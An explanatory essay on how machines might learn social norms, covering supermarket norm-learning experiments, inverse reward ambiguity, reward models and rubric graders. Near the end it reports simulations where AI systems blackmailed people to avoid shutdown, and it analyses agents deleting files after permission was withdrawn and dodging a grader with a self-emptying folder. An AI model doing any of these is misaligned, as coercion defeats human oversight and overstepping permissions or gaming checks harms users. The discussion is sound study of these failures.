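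In a shop that catches half of all thieves, stealing is worth 10 on average and buying is worth 30, so honest and unscrupulous shoppers both pay. Someone who watched them for a year would learn that they pay, but not whether they think they ought to.

### Obligations on the shop floor

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, describe a program that tries to learn explicit norms by watching shoppers. It works in a simulated supermarket with 27 kinds of food, where twelve monitors look for violations such as shoplifting, bumping into shelves, abandoning a cart and leaving through the entrance. The program doesn't see the monitors' rules. It applies three rules of its own to what it observes:

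- if it has seen only one action in a state, that action is obligatory there;
- if it has seen several actions in a state, each of them is permitted;
- if it has never seen an action in a state, that action is forbidden there.

In the first test, the shopper had to fetch a basket. The state was the shopper's position on a grid of 437 squares. The demonstrator was an agent that Scheutz and Little had trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the basket and penalties of 1 for each step and 50 for each violation. So the demonstrator had already learned from a reward function the conduct that the norm learner was supposed to discover.

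Of the 437 squares, 88 were inaccessible or next to the basket. After watching 1,000 runs, the program had found an "obligation" for 278 of the remaining 349, or 80 percent. A second agent then learned to fetch the basket while choosing only among obligatory and permitted actions. It succeeded nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an agent without these limits needed about 1,500 attempts to become good at the task.

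This comparison provides little evidence about norms. The faster agent starts with the expert's move for four squares out of five, and it would have been just as fast if the expert had stolen. A comparison with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, would be more informative, but Scheutz and Little leave that for later work.

Scheutz and Little also tried maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a statistical principle to choose among the many reward functions that fit the behaviour. It took about 50 hours and recovered a reward much like the demonstrator's, with 1,000 for the basket and a penalty of 1 per step. They conclude that the method is practical only for similarly simple tasks, but they ran it only on fetching the basket, and one slow run doesn't show how other versions would perform. They mention no penalty for violations in the recovered reward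 and say that it is no use for learning normative principles. A demonstrator that never hits a shelf gives an observer little idea of how bad hitting one would be.

Scheutz and Little's strongest result is about safety during training. Early on, an ordinary reinforcement learner on a full shopping trip could commit more than 50 violations in one attempt. An agent that chooses only among actions it has seen a well-behaved shopper take commits none, as long as every action has its intended effect. A shop manager would probably care more about this than about speed. But the guarantee is fragile. In the basket task, the state leaves out other shoppers, so a robot whose "obligation" is to go west could walk into somebody standing there. If something pushes the robot onto a square that no demonstrator visited, every action is forbidden, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that it would have no guidance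 on how to get out.

### The usual route

Suppose the baskets are two squares north and two squares west, across an open floor. Going north first is as quick as going west first, and neither route gets in anyone's way. If the demonstrator always goes north first, the program labels going north obligatory and going west forbidden. Scheutz and Little partly concede this problem when they write that their "obligations" may just be the best actions, but here going north first is only a habit, since going west first would be just as good.

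Their remedy is to watch more people. When a second shopper goes west, the program reclassifies both moves as permitted, so it gradually stops treating habits that differ between shoppers as norms. Malle and colleagues make a related point about a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it. People wait in line in much the same way but eat their ice cream in all sorts of ways, which suggests that a norm governs the line.

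However, uniform behaviour is weak evidence of a norm. Every customer opens the freezer before reaching for the peas, but no norm requires it. The rule also misses norms that people occasionally break. If one shopper in a thousand walks past the till with unpaid chicken, the program records two actions at the same spot and classifies both as permitted. Scheutz and Little rule this out by assuming that everyone they observe follows the same norms. Without that assumption, the method needs a way to identify which shoppers to ignore.

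A second program looks for more general duties. It compares two complete shopping trips, finds the places that both shoppers visited, and checks what changed between one shared place and the next. From one trip for chicken and another for lettuce, it derived four duties: get a basket, put something in it, pay, and leave the shop.

The demonstrator had been following a plan with these stages, so the program may have recovered the plan instead of the norms. Of the stages, only paying looks like a norm, and the learned version is still wrong because it faults someone who finds the chicken sold out and goes home without paying. The real norm is that shoppers must not leave with unpaid goods. The program could not distinguish the two rules by watching two shoppers who both bought something.

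A manager who read the list could delete "you must get a basket", as with other explicit norms. But if nobody checked the list, a robot would tell a customer carrying a single lettuce that she was breaking a rule.

### Customs and social norms

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an influential account of this difference in *The Grammar of Society* (2006) and later work. She asks what a person's preference for following a pattern depends on. People follow a custom because it suits each of them, whatever anyone else does. For example, they carry umbrellas in the rain to stay dry.

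People prefer to follow a social norm only if they have two expectations. One is empirical: they believe that enough other people follow it. The other is normative: they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. When the preference depends only on what others do, Bicchieri calls the pattern a descriptive norm. She contrasts all of these with moral rules, which a person follows regardless of what others do or expect. In a supermarket, the four might look like this:

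| Behaviour | If others stopped doing it | If nobody expected it of you |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a basket because your hands are full (custom) | You continue | You continue |
| Keeping left in the aisles (descriptive norm) | You stop | You continue |
| Queueing at the till (social norm) | You stop | You stop |
| Refusing to steal on principle (moral rule) | You continue | You continue |

On an ordinary day, an observer sees people doing all four things. The differences are in what people would do if their expectations changed, and Arnold and colleagues thought behaviour alone would not reveal counterfactuals of this kind. Even changing people's expectations cannot distinguish a convenient habit from a firm conviction, because the top and bottom rows are identical.

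### Evidence that separates them

Sanctions are the most obvious additional evidence. Nobody objects if you go west to reach the baskets, but somebody will if you leave with chicken you haven't paid for. Malle and colleagues regard the consequences of behaviour as critical for telling norms from desires. Such evidence is especially important for prohibitions, because people who obey a prohibition usually do nothing an observer could notice.

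The supermarket simulation contained this evidence. Its monitors penalised the demonstrator for each violation while it was learning to fetch the basket, but the norm learner observed only the finished performance, which had few or no violations left to penalise. If the norm learner had observed the early attempts and the penalties, it could have inferred that hitting a shelf is wrong and that going west isn't.

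Sanctions don't always distinguish a norm from a habit. Malle and colleagues point out that a community may never have needed sanctions to uphold a norm. A penalty may also be a price, which is how the parents in Haifa seem to have treated the fine for lateness. And a learner has to make use of the sanctions it sees. The neural networks in the *NormGym* experiment could observe signals of sanctions, yet they rarely completed their task without breaking the norm.

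Another clue that shoppers are following a norm is that they pay even when stealing would benefit them more. Suppose the shop with the trinket catches only one thief in 20. Stealing is then worth 55 and buying 30, so a shopper who knows the odds and still pays gives up 25, which convenience can't explain. The same reasoning distinguished the polite dinner guest from the man who dislikes apples, and it has the same weakness, because the observer must know what the shopper wants and believes. A man who wrongly thinks the shop catches half of all thieves will pay purely to protect himself.

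Observers can also wait for expectations to change, or change them. If the shop starts handing out numbered tickets, customers will probably stop standing in line and sit down. They were queueing because others did and expected them to, not because they enjoy standing. The tickets wouldn't affect how many customers take a basket.

### The shopper who likes cashiers

Even a costly choice leaves several explanations open. Suppose the shop never catches anybody, and a woman still pays 30 for a trinket that is worth 60 to her. All three sets of numbers below fit her choice:

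| Explanation | Leave without it | Buy | Steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing costs her 40 in guilt | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Chatting to the cashier is worth 40 | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| The values in the top row, reversed, with a shopper who always picks the worst | 0 | −30 | −20 |

The top two rows are another case of what Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Both predict the same behaviour until the shop installs self-service tills. Guilt would still make her pay, but if she only liked the cashier, buying would now be worth 30 and stealing 60, so she would steal.

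The bottom row comes from an argument by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Real people make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. A woman who hates trinkets and always does what she likes least behaves exactly like one who wants a trinket and chooses sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations is not enough to rule out the absurd one, which is almost as simple because it only adds an instruction to reverse the signs. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about human rationality that no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

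We reject the bottom row because we already know a good deal about people, and a machine would need to get that knowledge from somewhere. Milder versions are realistic: the nervous man might want the trinket and have no objection to theft, but be bad at estimating risk.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask when such ambiguity matters. For several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between options, they work out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same. They then ask whether those changes would affect the reward's intended use. By this test, the ambiguity between guilt and liking cashiers matters if the shop is about to replace its cashiers, but not if it will always have them.

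None of this favours explicit norms over rewards. "Pay for what you take" and "always visit the cashier" both fit everything the woman did, so a program that infers rules also needs either better evidence or stronger assumptions to choose between them.

### Assuming that everybody shares the norms

The learner in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024) relies heavily on a strong assumption that people want different things but mostly comply with the same norms. If several people with different interests all pass up something they would enjoy, a shared norm is a better explanation than a series of odd tastes.

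The learner starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each. It models agents as more likely to choose actions that are worth more to them, with the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose that taking an apple from a neighbour's land is worth 1 more than leaving it, and that a norm against taking it would reduce the value of taking it by 2. An agent then leaves the apple with probability 0.27 if there is no norm and 0.73 if there is one. Each time an agent leaves an apple, the odds that the norm exists are therefore multiplied by about 2.7.

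If the learner initially gives the norm a 5 percent probability, six such apples raise that above 95 percent. If the agents had no use for apples, each one left would multiply the odds by only about 1.8, and the learner would need eleven. Compliance is therefore stronger evidence of a norm when agents give up something they want.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this in a simulated world where agents eat apples that grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, an agent in the cleaner role had to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30 percent dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms.

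It learned most of the five norms in that time, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions of steps. It did badly on a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, giving it an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often didn't manage it in time, so the farmer seemed to have no such duty.

The newcomer also believed in many norms that nobody was following:

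| Share of the 300 steps observed | Practised norms that it found | Its norms that were practised |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

With longer observation, the newcomer found more of the real norms but also accepted more false ones. By the end, about two thirds of the norms it accepted were false. Some were near-duplicates, such as a duty to clean the river when it is 40 percent dirty, which anyone who cleans it at 30 percent also fulfils. Others came from mistaking a circumstance for a rule. The newcomer inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 percent dirty because it had never seen anyone do so, but the cleaners had never let the river get that dirty. Scheutz and Little's program makes the same mistake when it forbids whatever it hasn't seen.

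Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's framework answers part of the original objection to reward functions. Each agent maximises its own reward minus the expected penalty for breaking the norms it believes in. The norms are yes-or-no tests on an agent's history, so they can easily express a duty with a deadline, and an engineer can read the list. The agents still maximise reward, but they store their norms separately from their desires, much as Arnold and colleagues recommended.

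It is less clear that these are social norms. An agent's belief in a norm is a belief about how often others comply, and its designers also built in the wish to comply. No agent in the experiments sanctions another or thinks that others expect anything of it. In Bicchieri's terms, these are closer to descriptive norms. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan leave sanctions for later work, but point out that a sanction would give an agent both evidence of a norm and a motive to obey it.

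They also replaced agents with uninformed newcomers at regular intervals. The norm against picking apples where few were left survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties attached to a role often disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch.

Finally, they put three learners together with no experienced agents. Each tried out rules it was unsure about, the others took this as evidence that the rules were norms, and the group settled on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. A learner that expects to find norms can therefore help create them. If several such robots learned from each other in the supermarket, going north first really could become compulsory.

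### What the islanders say

An observer who can't tell a norm from a habit can ask. According to Malle and colleagues, people seldom state norms outright, since signs are rare and spoken instructions may be rarer. But when somebody does, a single sentence can convey both how common a practice is and how strongly the community demands it. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (Olson and Forbus, 2024) sets out a formal theory of how to combine such statements, with a worked example but no experiment.

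You are visiting an island whose inhabitants, the Flarps, may or may not have a norm about wearing shoes in public. In the library, your friend Mary, who has moved to the island, whispers that you don't have to wear them. Later, a café worker called Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on. You think Mary was probably saying what she believes, so you give her a reliability of 0.9. Demarcus was under pressure, so you give him 0.3.

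Mary's statement is ambiguous, because shoes could be optional or forbidden. Ordinary probability would require you to divide the 0.9 between these two possibilities. Olson and Forbus instead use belief functions, a method that lets you assign the whole 0.9 to "one or the other". The remaining 0.1 means that her statement tells you nothing. You treat Demarcus in the same way and multiply:

| | Demarcus reliable: shoes required (0.3) | Demarcus uninformative (0.7) |
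|---|---|---|
| Mary reliable: shoes not required (0.9) | Contradiction: 0.27 | Not required: 0.63 |
| Mary uninformative (0.1) | Required: 0.03 | Unknown: 0.07 |

You then discard the contradiction and rescale the rest, which gives a belief of 0.63 / 0.73, or about 0.86, that the Flarps think shoes aren't required. Another 0.10 or so remains uncommitted. Olson and Forbus count half of this in favour of the claim, bringing the total to 0.91, just above their chosen threshold of 0.9 for accepting it.

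Olson and Forbus suggest estimating the reliabilities by asking how often you would say what you really think in the speaker's position. They admit that this leaves a machine with a "cold start problem", because it has no such experience to draw on. They also warn that the method measures what a group believes rather than what is right, so a machine shouldn't act on the results without separate moral limits.

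The Flarps could also have a social norm about shoes that doesn't match what they individually believe. If the boss told Demarcus to enforce a rule, his shout is poor evidence of what he thinks but good evidence of what people demand in that café, and a visitor who wants to avoid trouble should probably put her shoes on. Olson and Forbus set external pressure aside because they want to learn beliefs. In Bicchieri's account, though, a norm can persist even when most people privately dislike it, as long as each believes that the others expect compliance. To learn norms, a system has to infer what people think others expect, as well as what they think themselves.

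### Demonstrations and comparisons together

Defenders of reward learning can also use more than one kind of evidence. *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. A person then compares two of the agent's runs at a time and chooses the better one. The program uses these choices to estimate how much weight each reward should have in the total, and it picks the pairs whose comparison will be most informative about the weights.

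In one test, an agent shared a small grid with six people who needed rescuing. It earned a reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher, but nothing for rescues. It had to learn about rescuing people from 50 demonstrations, and then from comparisons that always favoured the run with more people saved and used the fire only to break ties. The rival method learned a single reward from comparisons alone:

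| Method | Comparisons | People saved (of 6) | Steps spent fighting the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations and comparisons | 25 | 5.76 | 40 |
| Comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12 |

The difference in the number of questions is large, but the rival method had neither the demonstrations nor the reward for fighting the fire. Peschl and colleagues gave it extra comparisons to make up for this. Programs also stood in for the experts and the person answering the questions. In a larger test, the agent's behaviour matched the intended priorities much less closely when one answer in ten was random, and real people are seldom that consistent.

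That larger test is directly relevant to norms and habits. An agent had 50 steps in which to deliver packages, help people and clean floors, in a space with eight fragile vases. One expert demonstrated helping and another demonstrated cleaning, and both tried not to step on the vases. The agent learned very different mixtures of delivering, helping and cleaning depending on the answers it received. Nobody was asked about the vases, but with suitable priorities the agent still avoided them. It broke more of them as deliveries were given more weight, because the reward for deliveries didn't take vases into account.

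Peschl and colleagues then tried to corrupt the agent by leaving out the reward for deliveries and answering all 25 questions in favour of the run that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both learned rewards penalised breaking them and no weighting of the two could reverse that. This protects a norm that every expert respects while leaving people free to settle whatever the experts disagree about. It would also protect any pointless habit that both experts shared.

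## Reward models that read the whole conversation

Developers of language models usually learn norms from people's judgements rather than by watching people act. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and says which is better. A neural network called a reward model learns from many such comparisons to score any reply, and the developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this approach closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, because both infer a reward function from human data, but adds that the methods differ so much that people often treat them as separate fields.

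### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.82. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

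The gap reflects how reliably raters choose one reply over another, not how much the difference matters. Suppose 95 percent of raters prefer a tidy reply to one with a muddled layout, and 95 percent prefer a reply in which an agent doesn't read somebody's private letters to one in which it does. Both gaps are 2.94, but Malle and colleagues' scale of normative demand would put the two faults far apart.

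Different effects on a reply's score can also offset each other. An improvement that 80 percent of raters prefer adds 1.39 to the score. If the network sums such effects, three of these improvements add 4.16, and a reply that has all three but reads the letters scores higher than one that has none and leaves the letters unread. Raters might well prefer the second reply, but the network learns this only if the data contain pairs like this one.

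### Histories and evaluations

A reward model differs from the target of the 2017 critique both in what it scores and in what it learns from.

A reward model scores the prompt and the reply together, and in a conversation the prompt contains everything said so far. Given the robot waiter's log, it could score a turn towards the dining room differently depending on where the waiter had come from, without anyone adding that fact to the state. Arnold and colleagues objected to storing full histories because they almost never repeat, but a neural network can apply what it learned from one text to a similar one. In effect, the network does the "moral grouping" they described, although it may group the wrong histories together.

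A standard reward model gives one score to a whole reply. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the network produces an output at every token (a word or part of a word), but that only the last output is used, both in training and afterwards. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution, given the prompt and all the earlier steps. Developers use process reward models mainly for reasoning, where each step is labelled as correct or incorrect, but the same design could mark the step where an agent broke a rule.

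Raters' comparisons can also provide evidence about norms that behaviour does not. In a shop that catches most thieves, an observer can't tell honest customers from cautious ones, but a rater can reject advice on how to shoplift. However, a rater may prefer one reply only as a matter of taste, like a taste for milk in coffee, and the resulting label looks the same as an objection to theft. Raters also make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are not ground truth, since a rater may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

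An earlier experiment evaluated actions without the history. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) used a classifier that Frazier and others had already trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic in which one boy always behaves badly and the other well. The classifier was up to 90 percent accurate on the comic and about 84 percent on two other kinds of text. They used it to re-rank the actions of agents in small text worlds, such as one where a superhero can beat up an informant or take longer and do him a favour. This worked better than adding the classifier's score to the task reward. But the classifier scored one description of an action at a time, and the score could change with the wording, so Al Nahian and colleagues had 50 people write the descriptions to keep their own phrasing from determining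 the results.

### Permission to delete

Arnold and colleagues wanted people to be able to correct a machine while it was acting, before a mistake compounded. Withdrawing a permission is a correction of this kind.

Suppose Maya asks a language-model agent to back up her family's photos. In message 2 she says it may delete duplicates to save space. In message 30 she tells it not to delete anything else until she has spoken to her brother. At message 60 the disk is full. The agent can delete more duplicates and finish the backup, or stop and ask her.

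This norm has the same form as the care robot's duty to follow the patient's last signal. A reward model that reads all 60 messages has the information it needs to score the two replies correctly, and nobody had to decide in advance that permission was worth recording.

These models depend on the relevant messages still being in the conversation. If the system drops old messages to save room, it loses the permission before the withdrawal, which is fairly safe. Summarising could be worse, because a summary such as "user wants duplicates removed" keeps the purpose of the task but loses the restriction. If Maya withdrew permission yesterday in another session, or told the agent's developer by telephone, today's conversation may contain no sign of it, and reading the whole conversation is then no better than reading the present state.

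The agent and the reward model may also receive different amounts of the history. Suppose only the reward model's input shows whether Maya has withdrawn permission. Deleting scores 1 if the permission still stands and −4 if it doesn't, and asking scores 0.8 either way. If a fraction w of tasks includes a withdrawal, deleting scores 1 − 5w on average, which is more than 0.8 when w is below 0.04. An agent trained on tasks of which fewer than 1 in 25 include a withdrawal would therefore learn to delete without asking, even though the reward model scored every case correctly.

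### Why single replies may not test the norm

A reward model can hardly learn this norm from short exchanges, because they end before someone could give permission and then take it back. Long tasks help only if some of them include a withdrawal. If one comparison in 10,000 depends on a withdrawn permission, a reward model that gets all of these wrong loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, which no developer would notice.

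A subtler problem is that both replies in a pair follow the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt, and 50 to every reply to another, changes none of the probabilities. The comparisons therefore can't show whether it is better to be in a conversation where Maya's permission stands or in one where she has withdrawn it. This is harmless if the agent writes only one reply. But if it collects a score after every message, it may gain by steering towards conversations that happen to score well, for example by not mentioning Maya's brother.

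Comparing complete records of a task avoids this, because the grader then judges the steering too. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) presents a benchmark for such comparisons. The records run from 2 to 64 turns, with a median of nine, and the graders see the conversation and the agent's written reasoning, tool use and results. Within each pair, the user's intent and the environment stay the same and only the agent's course of action differs. This is a fair way to compare plans, but to find out whether a grader tracks permission, a tester would also have to keep the two courses of action fixed and change what the user had said.

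Four imaginary graders show what to look for. The table gives the reply that each would score higher:

| Maya's messages | Tracks permission | Rewards caution | Rewards finished work | Reacts to "don't delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission given | Delete | Ask | Delete | Delete |
| Given, then withdrawn | Ask | Ask | Delete | Ask |
| Given, withdrawn, given again | Delete | Ask | Delete | Ask |

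Three of the four graders would pass a test that used only the middle row. The test also needs the bottom row to catch the grader that reacts to the words.

### What graders respond to in long texts

Experiments on long documents suggest that such mistakes are common. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as graders on pairs of answers that they had to check against a text, with 150 pairs in each of seven length ranges up to 128,000 tokens. With texts under 1,000 tokens, one grader was almost always right on single-document questions. At 4,000 tokens all four did worse than chance, and at 128,000 one of them got every pair wrong in a reasoning task.

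Missing the relevant passage can't by itself explain a score of zero, because guessing would get half the pairs right. Tang and colleagues found that graders often stopped giving their answers in the required format, so some of the collapse comes from unusable verdicts. They also examined which parts of the text influenced the graders, and found that the graders failed to connect the answers with the passages that mattered. They attribute this to training that concentrates on qualities of the reply itself, such as helpfulness and safety. A grader trained this way would judge how politely the agent told Maya about the deletions but overlook message 30.

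Their remedy begins with a short text with only the critical passages. A strong model judges the answers from this text, and the program then adds the irrelevant material it had left out, keeping the judgement as the label. Training on these examples, together with further training to make verdicts and explanations agree, raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 31.3 to 43.9, modestly above the 37.5 that random choices would score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger commercial model, scored 40.9. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do far better.

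*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long replies, placing an error at different points. The models' performance varied with the position of the error and the length of the reply. Neither benchmark tests norms, but the finding matters for norms because an unauthorised deletion is no more acceptable in the middle of a long record than at the end.

The padding method could produce thousands of tasks in which someone withdraws permission, with little effort. It would also need something to identify message 30 as critical before training begins. Developers can easily do this for consent, but they are less likely to do it for a local custom that none of them has heard of.

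### What a choice between two replies conveys

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical pair of answers. The chosen answer is more cautious and mentions uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and leaves out an important caveat. We can't tell from the label whether the caveat, the tone or the length decided the choice. As with the shopper who might like cashiers, the ambiguity can be resolved by using pairs in which these features vary separately.

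The standard reward model scores each reply in a comparison separately, so its score can reflect the agent's options only if the prompt describes them, for example by mentioning that one apple is left in the basket. Comparisons therefore do not reliably supply the alternatives that Arnold and colleagues found missing. The rater also chooses between only two replies, which may leave out other options the agent had. If both replies delete Maya's photographs, the label will favour the more courteous deletion, even though the agent could have asked first.

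Some graders read both replies together, so their judgement of one can depend on the other and on which comes first. The benchmark for complete tasks therefore gives these graders each pair in both orders and averages the results.

A choice between replies reveals even less about reasons. It records which reply was preferred overall, but not the separate considerations behind that preference. Knoks and Slavkovik find the same fault in a single reward. In one of their examples, somebody breaks a promise to have dinner with a friend in order to save a drowning child, and the broken promise still matters. To learn this, the reward model needs another pair, in which the child is saved in both replies but only one includes an apology.

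Harm is even harder to judge, because the rater sees a record of what happened, or only the agent's account of it, and has to imagine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Graders with written principles

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that preference data may include critiques or annotations for particular rules as well as choices. Developers can also give the rules to the grader. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares replies using written principles, and its choices help train the reward model.

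A rubric goes further and scores a reply on separate questions. One for Maya's backup might be:

| Question | Points if yes | Delete, finish, report it | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it delete files after permission was withdrawn? | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Did it finish the backup? | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Did it say truthfully what it had done? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | −1 | 1 |

A plain preference score could rank these replies the same way, but here Maya can see what the −5 stands for and argue about it. The weights also give the rule priority, because a reply that follows it scores at least 0 and one that breaks it scores at most −1, however good the rest of the reply is.

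The wording has the same problem as the sliced apple example. An agent could move the duplicates to a folder that empties itself overnight, and a literal grader would find that the agent had deleted nothing. A language model reading the record can probably recognise this trick, which is an advantage over a logical formula. But the same flexibility makes its verdicts harder to predict, and the reasons it writes down may not be the ones that determined its verdict. Tang and colleagues found graders whose explanations contradicted their verdicts.

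A rubric makes the norm explicit for the people training the agent, but the agent may receive only the total score. It could learn never to delete without permission and still be unable to tell Maya why it stopped, unless the developers also give it the principle and train it to cite that principle. The hybrid that Arnold and colleagues proposed put the norms inside the agent, so that the agent could reason with them when something unexpected happened.

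### Predicting what people will say

Language models have become good at predicting everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They had 555 Americans each rate how appropriate 50 of the scenarios were, from 0 to 9, and asked language models to predict the average ratings.

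GPT-4.5's predictions differed from the participants' average ratings by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. When Strimling and colleagues rounded its predictions to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 of the 555 participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each beat at least 96 percent of participants.

The comparison was a little unfair to the people, because they gave their own views while the models had to predict the average. A woman who knows that most people dislike kissing at the cinema, but doesn't mind it herself, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard. Even allowing for some unfairness, the result supports Russell's hope that machines could learn a great deal about human standards from what people have written.

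The models also made similar mistakes. People rated reading in church at 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of hymn books, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Most of the models rated mumbling at the cinema as less appropriate than people did. The errors of each pair of models were correlated, at between 0.29 and 0.60, so using one model to check another catches fewer mistakes than using two independent judges would.

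None of the scenarios includes what happened beforehand. Laughing at an interview may be fine after the interviewer's joke and dreadful after a question about redundancies, but the participants and the models saw only the behaviour and the place. The study is good evidence that text can reveal which norms people hold, but it doesn't test whether a model can apply a norm that depends on earlier events.

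Models did much worse when they had to work out the situation from a video. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about clips filmed from a participant's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and helping conflicts with keeping a safe distance. The model picks the best of five actions and then the best justification. The best model got both right 54 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 25 percent for always giving the same answer. Without the video, that model scored 22 percent.

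The gap is partly a product of the design, since Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the video, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. In a sample of 100 questions, over 70 percent of the models' errors came from reasoning about norms, and under 25 percent from misperceiving the scene. One model, o4-mini, chose the right action 60 percent of the time but both the right action and justification only 50 percent of the time, so about one in six of its correct actions came with a wrong reason. The models also picked their justifications from a list, so even a correct justification may not have guided the choice of action.

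Even perfect predictions of how people judge each other might not apply to how they judge machines. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide money with another. Participants rated the choices as less appropriate when a language model made them on someone's behalf than when a person did. Similarly, Maya might forgive her brother for deleting a few duplicates but not an agent that did the same.

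### Acting on the norm

An AI system may do something even when it can predict that people would disapprove. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes controlled simulations from 2025 in which AI systems with harmless business goals resorted to threats, including blackmail, to avoid being shut down. In their written reasoning, the systems acknowledged that this was unethical but treated it as necessary for the goal. *Follow the Norm* argues that norms learned by answering moral questions may become factors in a strategic calculation once the system starts to act. The simulations show that knowing a norm is not enough to keep a system within it, though they can't show how often such conduct happens in ordinary work because they were built to provoke it. Maya's agent is in a similar position when her instruction would stop it from finishing a backup.

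Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied conduct directly in a game played by pairs of people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and both wanted to cross a junction first. Each player began with 50 points, lost some for changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the driver with −100 and the pedestrian with −150.

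Yang and colleagues studied 3,456 crossings by 96 people and identified three principles that separated good crossings from bad ones. It should be clear early who will go first, one player should keep going while the other yields, and the player with the better position or speed should usually have priority. They then let five language models take over at 6,924 recorded moments. When the prompt contained only the situation and the scoring rules, three of the five models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people did, but did not cross first more often. When the prompt also included the principles, the risk for these three fell below the human level, and they crossed first as often as people did.

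The models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small, fast programs to copy one of them and paired these programs with people. With the principles, the two players' combined score was almost four times as high as without them, and 43 percent higher than for two human players. However, a simple instruction to put avoiding collisions first came within 12 percent of that score, which implies that it beat the human pairs by about 28 percent. The scoring helps explain such gains, because a pair can earn at most 150 from a clean crossing and loses 250 in a collision. Going from one collision in ten to none could therefore raise the average from 110 to 150 with no other improvement.

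Yang and colleagues also trained programs to imitate the human players, but none matched the language model that had the principles. The program trained only on the best crossings did worse than those trained on a mixture, and they suggest that it never learned to recover from a bad start. They conclude that neither imitation nor task rewards can recover the norms. The comparison favours the principles, though, because the language model already had a great deal of prior knowledge, while the imitators had only the crossings to learn from.

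Yang and colleagues report that the same principles also worked as terms in a reward for reinforcement learning, while agents that received only the task's reward still did badly. So a numerical reward could represent these norms once somebody had worked out what they were. The study also shows that explicit norms may not stay explicit after training. The principles were written in the language model's prompt, but the small program that learned to act on them does not contain that text.

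### Has the objection been met?

In a later paper, *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, the critics reduced their case against reward functions to three complaints: Markov rewards can't capture temporally complex norms, reward functions are hard to interpret, and they can be hard to carry over to new environments.

A defender of reward learning can argue that scale and richer input have solved most of these problems. The model reads the whole conversation, so the reward is no longer Markov in the latest message. A model that predicts Americans' views of 555 situations better than almost any American has clearly learned something that generalizes, and it learned this from text without anyone listing the norms. The reward is still hard to interpret, but a rubric at least shows what earns points.

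A critic can answer that the hard choices remain and that other people now make them. Someone decides how much history the grader sees, which tasks are in the data, what question the raters answer and what goes into the rubric. In 2017 the designer had to know that the waiter's last room mattered. Now the designer has to make sure that some training tasks include a withdrawn permission, and that the grader responds to the withdrawal rather than to the agent's cautious tone.

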